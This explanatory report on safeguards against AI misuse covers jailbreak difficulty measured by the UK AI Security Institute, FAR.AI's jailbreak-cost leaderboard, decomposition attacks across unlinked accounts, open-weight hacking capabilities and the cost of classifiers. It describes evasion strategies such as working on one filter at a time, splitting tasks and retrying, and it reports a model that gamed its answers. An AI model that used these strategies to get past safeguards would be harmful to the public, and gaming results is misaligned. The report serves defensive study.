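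An attacker who can tell which filter blocked a request has a further advantage, because they can work on one filter at a time. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, getting past one takes ten attempts on average, so beating them in turn takes about 20. Beating both at once takes about 100 if their failures are independent. Working on one filter at a time helps only if the attacker can combine both solutions in one request, but services still have good reason to show the same error message whichever filter blocked the request.

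### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 leading models since November 2023. Its red team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. But for biological misuse, a universal jailbreak took about 40 times as much expert time to find on one model as on another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

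Davies gives rough times for this and two other comparisons in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the red team he leads at the Institute.

| What the red team compared | Easier to break | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | about 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Other harms and biological misuse, on one model | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

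The 40-fold rise is the difference between two particular models, not an average for the industry. The red team broke the older model with a public attack it already knew, so part of the rise may come from the newer model's developer blocking familiar attacks. That is a real improvement, especially against people who copy attacks from the internet. But because the red team already knew the attack, the ten minutes it spent on the older model are a poor measure of how long it would take to invent one.

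The times also come from specialists who had practised for two years, and a beginner might need far longer or never succeed. The AI Security Institute adds that it measured whether the model complied, not whether the answers were accurate or a novice could use them.

For anyone comparing prohibitions, the most important gap is the one within a single model. The company had put dedicated work into a narrow set of biological requests, and requests outside that set were about 30 times quicker to unlock. A good result for biology is therefore little guide to how the same product handles other forbidden material, and vice versa. Davies points out that people on social media quickly get toxic output from a model whose published biology results look strong, and both findings can be correct.

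In a red-teaming competition that the Institute helped run, models that scored higher on a test of difficult science questions resisted attacks slightly better, but the differences were small compared with the 40-fold rise. Some researchers had hoped that greater capability alone would make models hard to jailbreak, since a smarter model should see through a trick. Davies attributes most of the progress to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training. SecureBio's test fits this, since the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra was very capable but depended on its classifiers to refuse one kind of dangerous request.

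### Pricing a universal jailbreak

Red-team hours are hard to compare between companies because each team uses its own methods. To allow comparison, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against several companies' models in July 2026 and estimated the cost of breaking each one. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

The researchers began with 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers generated 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. They applied these to 360 forbidden requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half asked for specific technical details without stating a purpose, and half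 were openly harmful.

Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three stages. A combination first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, and then on half of 24. The researchers ran those that passed on all 72 requests in that domain and counted any that worked on at least 75% as universal jailbreaks. The cost estimate is the average amount an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend on random search before finding one.

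| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, reports that breaking Grok 4.5's safeguards cost only $24 for cyberattacks alone. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every combination.

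Expertise made a large difference on the two weak models. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations worked, compared with 77% of the expert ones, even though the red-teamer had not designed the expert combinations for any particular model. They mostly did better in domains where random search had already succeeded, so they exploited known weaknesses more efficiently and did not reveal new kinds of weakness.

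The $14,000 is a lower limit because the random search found no working combination. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share is probably below about 0.3%. Working combinations are therefore probably rare, but there could still be as many as 300,000 among the 100 million possible. Some of the gap in estimated costs may also reflect what each company charges for queries, rather than how well its models resist attack. The costs differ by a factor of more than 200. Random search succeeded on Grok 4.5 about once in 16 tries, and the upper limit for the strongest models, about once in 330, is only about 20 times lower.

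Grading errors probably hid some jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers, and compared its grades with their own on 600 examples. The model wrongly marked only 2.3% of failures as successes, but it missed 23.6% of real successes and about a third of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% threshold. The misses can't have been entirely even, because the expert combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Even so, they weaken the finding that Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology.

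The leaderboard also leaves out the strongest attacks. Every combination was fixed in advance, whereas the Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers, which took months to develop, adapts to the target's responses. The researchers also didn't check whether the forbidden answers were correct. Disguising a request can make a model less able to answer it, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable. At launch, FAR.AI called the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". That is fair for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The result is much more conclusive for the other two models, because a few hundred dollars was enough to break them.

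Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of the models released since July, using attacks from public red-teaming competitions. For requests about chemical weapons, a single attempt has an estimated 1.4% chance of breaking the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The Gemini model's figure for biological weapons is 6.2%. If attempts were independent, ten of them would break the chemical safeguards about 13% of the time on the OpenAI model and 44% on Google's. These percentages do not measure universal jailbreaks, so they don't show whether Google has closed the gap that FAR.AI found.

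Hours, dollars and percentages measure different aspects of an attack. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports an industry proposal for a common scale, similar to the severity scores security teams give software flaws. It would grade a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, its scope and how easy it is to use.

### Which layers developers use

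GovAI's August 2026 survey of safeguards against extreme misuse divides current practice into three levels. Training-data filtering and later training change the model itself. Monitoring and access control apply once people are using it. Evaluations before release inform decisions about how to release a model and what safeguards it needs. The Frontier Model Forum also lists data filtering and unlearning among its member companies' common measures, along with others that protect the whole system.

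Anthropic and OpenAI have used several of these layers for more than a year, and Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the two best models to this experience. Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. Both companies then kept testing and repairing these defences. The leaderboard measures only whether attacks worked, so we can't tell from it whether Grok and Gemini lacked a layer or had weaker versions of the same layers.

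Timm and colleagues recommend that developers who want to catch up use checks that each examine different material, which should make them less likely to miss the same attacks. One option is to monitor the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. An attacker can tell the model to disguise its answer, but the developer does not have to train the private reasoning to follow such instructions, so harmful plans may stay readable there. Another option is a probe on the model's internal activations, which reflect how the model interpreted the request, however the attacker phrased it. The researchers base this advice on published defences and their own red-teaming, and did not measure how much each layer contributes.

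### Harm assembled from permitted answers

All the safeguards discussed so far look for something forbidden in a request, an answer or a conversation. A decomposition attack avoids this by splitting a harmful task into separate requests, each of which is acceptable and gets an acceptable answer. The attacker then combines the answers elsewhere. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), an early formal account of the problem, contrasts this with a jailbreak, in which the model still has to produce forbidden text that an output detector could catch.

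Blocking the separate parts of a harmful task is difficult. In hacking, for example, a malicious program may need to read files, compress data and send it over a network, and ordinary programmers ask for help with all of these every day.

If all the requests come from one account, the service can record what it has already supplied and refuse the last missing part. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, study attackers who use several accounts that the service can't connect. Their basic argument is that the service receives identical requests whether three strangers each ask for a different part of a task or one attacker asks for all three parts through three accounts. Any rule based on those requests must therefore treat both cases alike, either refusing the strangers or supplying the attacker.

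Adding an output detector doesn't help, because the answers would also be identical. Neither does adding a probe on the model's activations, or anything else the service computes from the requests. With these tools, the service may recognise more accurately what each part does, but it still can't tell who will combine the parts.

Sun and colleagues then calculate the lowest price of protection, in harmless requests blocked. Suppose a task has three parts, and during the attack 10, 25 and 40 ordinary users happen to ask for the same things. The cheapest defence is to block everyone who asks for the first part, which turns away ten people. If the service is willing to turn away only five on average, it can do this half the time, and the attack then succeeds the other half. In general, for an attacker who makes one attempt at each part,

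lowest possible attack success rate = 1 − B/D

where B is the average number of harmless requests the service blocks. D is the number it would have to block to stop every protected task, counting only the cheapest part of each. Once B reaches D, the attack success rate is zero.

The researchers applied this to 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions. Even a defender who recognised every function perfectly would have to block 1,998 of the harmless requests, or 17.5%, to stop every task. That percentage applies only to requests that resemble part of an attack. If such requests made up 1% of a service's traffic, the service would block fewer than two in every thousand harmless requests overall. But all of those refusals would affect people who do that kind of work, such as security engineers.

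The result depends on the attacker's accounts looking like ordinary users' accounts. If the ordinary users who request a function are mostly long-standing customers and the attacker uses new accounts, the service can block new accounts while affecting few ordinary users. Telling the attacker apart becomes hard when honest users also have new accounts.

Retries help the attacker further. If a service approves each request for a part with probability r, and the attacker can try R times for each of n parts, the chance of getting them all is [1 − (1 − r)^R]^n. With four parts and r = 0.5, the attacker gets all four about 6% of the time with one try per part, 88% with five and over 99% with ten. A service can prevent this only by refusing at least one of the parts every time, including to honest users.

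Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, ranging from no defence to one that knew exactly which function each request was for. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same functions and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every policy either exceeded those limits or failed to stop the attacks. On types of task the defences had not seen before, the attacks succeeded on the first attempt at least 99% of the time. In a separate test, a program that learned only from which requests got through succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for an attacker that never changed its approach.

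These success rates apply to tasks the researchers already knew could be split. Of the 491 artificial tasks in the main selection, only 262 qualified. In the others, some of the separate answers failed their tests or did not work together. The attacker also had its own capable open model, with its refusals removed, to divide each task and assemble the answers. Code suits this attack because a program can test each part immediately. A novice assembling a laboratory procedure would have no such test, so the results may not carry over to biology.

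AI agents give the defender another chance to catch misuse, because they act as well as answer questions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that when a task is split across requests, the agent typically does something harmful by itself, such as accessing passwords, several requests before the task is complete. A monitor that watches the agent's actions could intervene in time. A classifier that reads one prompt at a time can catch only harm that is visible in a single message.

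### Does it help to raise the cost?

The proof by Sun and colleagues rules out a complete defence under their assumptions, but an incomplete safeguard can still be useful if evading it takes enough effort. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, shows how a developer could argue that the risk remaining with its safeguards in place is low. Red-teamers first estimate the effort needed to evade the safeguards. The developer then puts that estimate into a mathematical model of how much the AI assistant would help people do harm.

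There is good evidence that developers can make jailbreaking harder. The Institute's experts went from needing minutes to needing hours, and FAR.AI's random search found nothing on two leading models. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, used to be pessimistic about defending models against misuse. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he is now relatively optimistic that careful deployment can contain the worst risks, partly because models' reasoning and internal states can be monitored. Davies is more cautious. He expects attackers to keep developing better methods and thinks defenders are still a long way from solving the problem of dedicated opponents. The two views are compatible, since a defence can stop someone with a few hundred dollars and still fail against a team that has months to work on it.

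Making a decomposition attack more expensive takes different measures. A service that blocks only 1% of the harmless requests for a function will also block few of the attacker's, so an attacker who splits a task into four parts would need barely more than four requests. The main expense would then be the accounts. Sun and colleagues suggest linking accounts to real identities more reliably, making new accounts costly, or limiting certain functions to authorised users. These measures all need information or controls from outside the conversation, and they make the service less private and less convenient for honest users.

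Deterrence also weakens once somebody has paid to find a universal jailbreak, because it can be shared and works until the developer notices and fixes it. Attackers can instead switch to a model that is easier to break. Someone who would have to spend over $14,000 searching for a jailbreak for one model could have broken Grok 4.5 for $58, if Grok 4.5 was capable enough to help them.

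## What can still be enforced once the weights are public?

Anyone who downloads a model can run it without its classifiers and train away its refusals. The only technical safeguard the developer can still count on is having left harmful material out of the training data, and that works only until someone teaches the model that material. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) adds that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, control access, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model.

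A licence still applies after the weights are downloaded. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, attached restrictive terms to the weights of its model Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Such terms may influence a business that could be sued, but they are unlikely to stop an anonymous attacker.

### Refusals in open models

Attackers often have no refusals to remove. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks but complied after a few retries.

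Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was more capable and no more reluctant to carry out attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Irregular's result is consistent with theirs.

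Better refusal training would stop some casual misuse, but a developer still has to ask what the model can do after somebody removes that training. OpenAI tried to find out before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, with specialised training data and access to tools such as a web browser. Overall, the altered model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model. In biology, it was at most marginally better than the best open models already available.

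Training-data filtering is usually harder to undo than refusal training, although its strength varies greatly. The models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, while the filtered protein models regained the missing capabilities for less than $100, and the image models trained on few images of children did so in 16 minutes. Filtering probably works even less well against hacking, because so much of hacking is ordinary programming.

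### Kimi K3 before and after its release

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, or from attacking a simulated network. Nobody outside Moonshot had yet been able to alter the weights, so these were the safeguards as the company had built them.

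The institutes used two tests. ExploitBench covers 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and measures how far a model gets toward taking control. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The closed models' ExploitBench score in the table comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

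| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 was far behind the best closed models, but it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs. One success is too few to estimate a reliable success rate, though an attacker can keep trying after failed runs. The simulation was easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network and faced no active defenders.

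For an attacker, the gap between K3 and the closed models may be smaller than these scores suggest. The institutes switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, which the public can't do. An attacker who can't bypass those safeguards might get more help from K3 than from a much more capable closed model.

### Moonshot removes hacking material

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried to limit what its next open model could do. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with a lot more training after the initial stage, much of it reinforcement learning on practice tasks.

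Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at exploiting flaws as this training grew. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement to security tasks among the reinforcement-learning exercises and to security material in the general data used for mid-training, a stage between the initial training and the final one. Moonshot removed both from the version it intended to publish and kept the general coding material.

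Moonshot then compared versions of the model on an in-house test with recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task. It succeeded only if it made the target run code of the attacker's choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's results for two other open models.

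| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with hacking material removed | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, a single attempt would succeed 54% of the time without the removal and 42% with it. The removal would then raise the number of attempts an attacker needs for a 95% chance of success from four to six.

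### Why hacking comes back when pathogens may not

Moonshot's explanation is that general coding skill carries over to hacking. A model that can work on a large program has learned to follow what the code does, notice where it behaves unexpectedly, write new code and fix its errors. Removing these abilities would make the model worse at programming, a large part of what its customers want.

If a hacking technique is missing from a model's training data, the model can rediscover it by trial and error, because it can test its own attacks by running the program and reading the result. A missing fact about a pathogen is different because someone has to discover it in a laboratory.

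Irregular's work on GLM-5.3 shows how ordinary training material can help a model find software flaws. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws that researchers had deliberately inserted into open-source software. According to Pogorelec, code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. A filter for hacking material would probably not remove that code, because it consists of normal programs.

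A model can also get the information it needs from public documents at the time of the attack. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the period between when a security fix is published and when users receive it. In a controlled experiment, GLM-5.3 used published fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, with about $1,000 of computing. Since the fixes were new, no training-data filter could have removed them.

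However, Moonshot's comparison is weaker evidence for its explanation than it looks, because K3.1 Pro started from K3 and Moonshot reports removing material only from the later training. K3.1 Pro presumably retained whatever K3 had learned about security in its initial training, and the extra coding practice may have made it better at using that knowledge. To test whether coding skill itself carries over to security, someone would have to train a model from the beginning without security material, as EleutherAI did for biology.

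K3 also complicates the explanation, because it was strong at general coding but much weaker at exploits. The Decoder offers a possible reason, based on a US government official's allegation that Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's models. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about hacking. If that is what happened, Anthropic's safeguards accidentally filtered Moonshot's training data. The allegation is disputed, and K3 may just have had less training on long, difficult tasks than K3.1 Pro. Either way, its results suggest that hacking skill doesn't automatically rise with coding scores.

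### What the 81% doesn't settle

Moonshot has not published the test, so outsiders can't check the scores or see how hard the tasks are. The tasks are evidently easier than those in ExploitBench. Each one required the model to run code on the target, and K3 solved a third of them, but it never managed to run code using any of the 41 Chrome flaws. A score of 81% therefore doesn't mean that K3.1 Pro could exploit four out of five flaws in well-defended software. Comparing the two versions of the model is more informative than either score alone, because both were given the same test.

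The launch post also doesn't address fine-tuning. An attacker could easily find training material, because defenders publish descriptions of flaws to help each other. The model's size is a greater obstacle. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights would occupy about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, and altering them would require far more equipment than the experiments on small models did. But an attacker has little reason to do that to regain less than ten percentage points.

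The weights of K3.1 Pro became public on November 4. A month later, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked it first among open-weight models in general ability. By then, nobody seems to have published an independent test of its hacking ability or of whether fine-tuning restores what Moonshot removed.

### What a hosting site can enforce

Most people get open models from a few websites, and those sites can enforce rules that a downloaded model can't. Hugging Face, the largest, stores weights for download and hosts Spaces, which are apps that people can use in a browser.

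In July 2026, AI Forensics, the nonprofit that had earlier sampled Grok's pictures, published *Unmoderated by Design*, an investigation of these apps. The researchers examined widely used Spaces and created some of their own. Of the requests they monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about three-fifths of all monitored requests) were for undressing or otherwise sexualising a person. Nearly 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor.

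The researchers also identified nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces and asked each, in one plain request, to undress a person who did not exist. Seven complied. Only 3% of the Spaces they audited showed any sign of an output detector, although Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual images made without consent.

Spaces are hosted, so they can use all the safeguards that are lost when a model is downloaded. Hugging Face could test image-editing Spaces before listing them, require them to screen requests and finished pictures, and close the accounts of repeat offenders. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically finds Spaces capable of undressing people. Removing every model that can do this would also remove many useful image editors, but a site could allow those models in Spaces that have a working output detector.

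A letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress asked Hugging Face what review it carried out before an image-editing Space became public. This is more useful than asking whether the model refuses requests, because Hugging Face can decide what it offers on its site even if the model will draw anything it is asked to.

A site that hosts downloadable models has to judge them by their purpose. Many deepfake models are small add-ons that teach a general image model to draw one particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found more than 34,000 downloadable variants intended to produce pictures of identifiable people, most of them on the site Civitai. When an add-on is named after an actress and advertised with sexual pictures, its purpose is far clearer than when someone asks a model to edit an unlabelled photograph. The host can remove the add-on without having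 to recognise faces.

Removing a model from one site has limited effect if another site accepts the same files. Civitai banned deepfakes of real people in May 2025, around the time its payment processor suspended service, according to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn*. That July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had then uploaded deleted models to Hugging Face. When Transformer sent Hugging Face links to such models, the company removed some but not all of them and did not ban the most prolific uploaders, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

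Even a strict host can't delete copies of a model that people already have, but it can stop recommending the model to newcomers. Someone who would use a website to make a fake nude of a classmate may not be willing to learn how to install an image model.

### The case for releasing the weights

Open weights have benefits that a hosted service can't fully match. AISI points out that people can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer and adapt it to their own work. The developer can't later change or withdraw it, which helps researchers who need to repeat an experiment. Some safety research also requires direct access to the weights.

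Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of people commercial services had little reason to serve. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them. East African farmers can diagnose a diseased cassava leaf without a signal because the model is small enough to run on a phone.

Open weights also help defenders. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely receive a security review, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models while fighting off an attack by OpenAI's agents in July. A model that refused anything resembling an attack might have been less useful for that defence.

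Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* adds that weights alone don't make a hacking system. An attacker also needs computing power and software that lets the model use tools. This constrains attackers who use very large models, but low prices have made it less important. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its network attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models it tested.

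### How much time can a developer buy?

Even if safeguards on open models can't last, they may delay misuse until defenders are ready. The length of that delay depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones.

Raschka measures how far an open model trails closed ones by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index of general ability. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released and 93 days behind on December 3, because the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model is released. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

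Other estimates use different tests. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability during the first part of 2026, and Mozilla calculated a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of tasks models can complete. For hacking, AISI compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used the newer GLM-5.3.

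| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | about 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Open models seem to lag somewhat further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability, but whether the hacking lag is still shrinking is unclear. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and a shorter range later. Barry's October figure is at the top of that later range, although he used a different test. All these estimates start from a closed model's public release, and laboratories may have had equally capable models in private for some time before that.

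A few months can be useful if defenders have early access. Claude Mythos Preview could build complete exploits by itself, and Anthropic initially gave it to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Five months after the model was announced, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. But finding a flaw protects users only once the software's maker has fixed it and they have installed the fix, and the Firefox experiment shows that attackers can take advantage of the delay.

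Lawyers and security writers disagree about how much of this window remains. Lawfare argues that freely available models are already extremely useful for some offensive work, so organisations should prepare for attacks now. That weakens the case for relying on a delay, but defenders could still use a head start on the new abilities that future models will bring.

Moonshot's rule is that its open weights should not extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company says K3.1 Pro stayed behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The rule sets no fixed limit, so the permitted level rises whenever closed models improve. Under the rule, an ability also counts as available to everyone even if a company's classifiers restrict its use, so an open model can comply and still give attackers something new.

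*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an AI company that releases open models, proposes a stricter process in which the developer widens access in stages, choosing the most open option the evidence supports at each stage. Under this process, showing that a model adds no new dangerous ability is important but not sufficient. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of release based on demonstrated safety. Under either approach, a developer can publish a model later if defences improve, but it can't take back a published model that proves more dangerous than expected.

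Filtering adds to the delay only if no other developer releases a model with the missing ability first. On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash already scored higher than the filtered K3.1 Pro, so filtering kept the best open score at 85.7% instead of letting it rise to 90.5%. The next open model with stronger coding skills could erase that difference without any fine-tuning by attackers. A filter for pathogens could last longer, because stronger coding skills don't supply missing laboratory results.

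## What does each safeguard cost, and who pays?

Developers pay for training-data filtering and refusal training before they release a model, and classifiers then add to the cost of every request. Classifier errors can also harm people outside the company, such as a chemist whose question is wrongly blocked or a woman shown in a fake nude picture that the classifier misses.

### Costs paid once

EleutherAI estimates that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* used 0.83% of the computing that went into training the model. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors, or 2,880 processor-hours. It would have cost about $11,500 at the rate for the protein-model experiments, which was roughly $4 per processor-hour.

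The filter's share of training compute should shrink as models grow. The classifier processes each flagged document once, whatever the model's size, while training compute grows with both the amount of text and the size of the model. For a model ten times as large, trained on the same text, the share would fall to about 0.08%. A developer can also train several models on the same filtered text.

The filter also leaves the developer with less text to train on. EleutherAI's strong filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of training. It used only the word list. Skipping the classifier saves computing but discards more harmless text, so a developer would not face both the full computing bill and the full 8.42% loss.

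Filtering the training data takes knowledge away from everyone who uses the model. When Rathi and Radford filtered out medical tokens, their model's answers to health questions became about four times less coherent and relevant. Few developers would filter out all of medicine, but a virologist would have the same problem with a model that lacks virology. The AI Security Institute found that filtering protein models was selective, which is good for most biologists but concentrates the loss on those who study viruses.

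Mistakes in a training-data filter can be expensive because fully correcting them requires retraining the model. The cost of refusal training is harder to estimate because it is part of the training that turns a model into a useful assistant.

### Costs paid on every request

Anthropic estimated that its first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running a model. It applied its public prices for the model and the classifiers to 1,000 exchanges from its chat service, which averaged about 19,300 tokens of prompt and 600 of answer. The classifiers used a smaller, cheaper model and generated almost no text, but they had to process every exchange in full. The estimate assumes an efficient set-up, so the cost on a live service could be higher.

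The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the separate checks it replaced, because a larger model now had to read the answers. Anthropic then reduced the compute with a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The first classifier never refuses anything itself, so it can be oversensitive without annoying users. But it has to flag nearly every attack, because the second classifier checks only the exchanges the first one flags.

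Suppose the first check costs a fraction c of what the second costs and escalates a share q of the exchanges. Compared with running the second classifier on everything,

relative cost of the cascade = c + q

Anthropic's first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. Running the two as a cascade therefore cost about 43% as much as running the second classifier on all traffic (0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43). The total saving over the original exchange classifier was 5.4-fold. Much of it came from a newer model and more efficient software, which had made the second classifier about three times cheaper even without the cascade.

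The first check now accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation, so Anthropic replaced it with a probe. A model produces thousands of activations for every token and normally discards them after use. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, this would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

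A single token can trigger a false alarm, so Anthropic trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens. The training also gives the most weight to the points where the probe's harm score is highest. Otherwise, the probe might learn to flag the harmless opening of an answer that later becomes harmful.

In the production system, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. With c close to zero, the formula gives 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier 0.43, which matches the eightfold saving Anthropic reports. For escalated exchanges, the system combines the probe's score, weighted at 0.55, with the second classifier's, weighted at 0.45. In tests on past attacks, the mistakes of a probe and a classifier were less correlated than those of two classifiers, and combining a probe with a classifier caught more attacks than using either alone.

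| Design | Computing cost (separate checks = 100) | Requests refused | Refused per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt classifier and output detector | 100 | 0.073% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 380 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 360 |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 500 |

Anthropic says in its announcement that the production system adds about 1% to the computing needed to serve Claude Opus 4's traffic. The percentage would probably be higher for a model that needs less computing, because the second classifier uses the same amount whichever model it protects.

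A classifier that adds 23.7% to the computing used for answers requires more computing overall than a filter that adds 0.83% to training once the service has used about 3.5% as much computing on answers as on training. If the classifier adds only 1%, that point comes at 83%. The comparison is rough because the figures come from very different models, but it suggests that computing use is no longer a strong reason to prefer one safeguard over the other. Anthropic acknowledges that the first version's overhead made its models more expensive to use, so customers may have paid for part of it.

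### How many harmless requests get blocked?

Anthropic's announcement compares a false-refusal rate of 0.38% for the first classifiers with 0.05% for the new system. At those rates, the first classifiers would wrongly block 3,800 of every million harmless requests, and the new system would block 500. The first rate comes from a small sample, with 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so sampling error alone would allow a true rate between about 0.2% and 0.6%. It also applies only to a version that looked for chemical weapons. The same paper gives several other rates for the first generation.

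| What the classifiers looked for | Harmless requests tested | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Ordinary conversations | 0.38% |
| Weapons of mass destruction generally | Ordinary traffic | 1.74% |
| Chemical weapons | School and college chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| Chemical weapons | Chatbot users' chemistry questions | 3.4% |
| Chemical weapons | Graduate-level chemistry questions | 26.05% |

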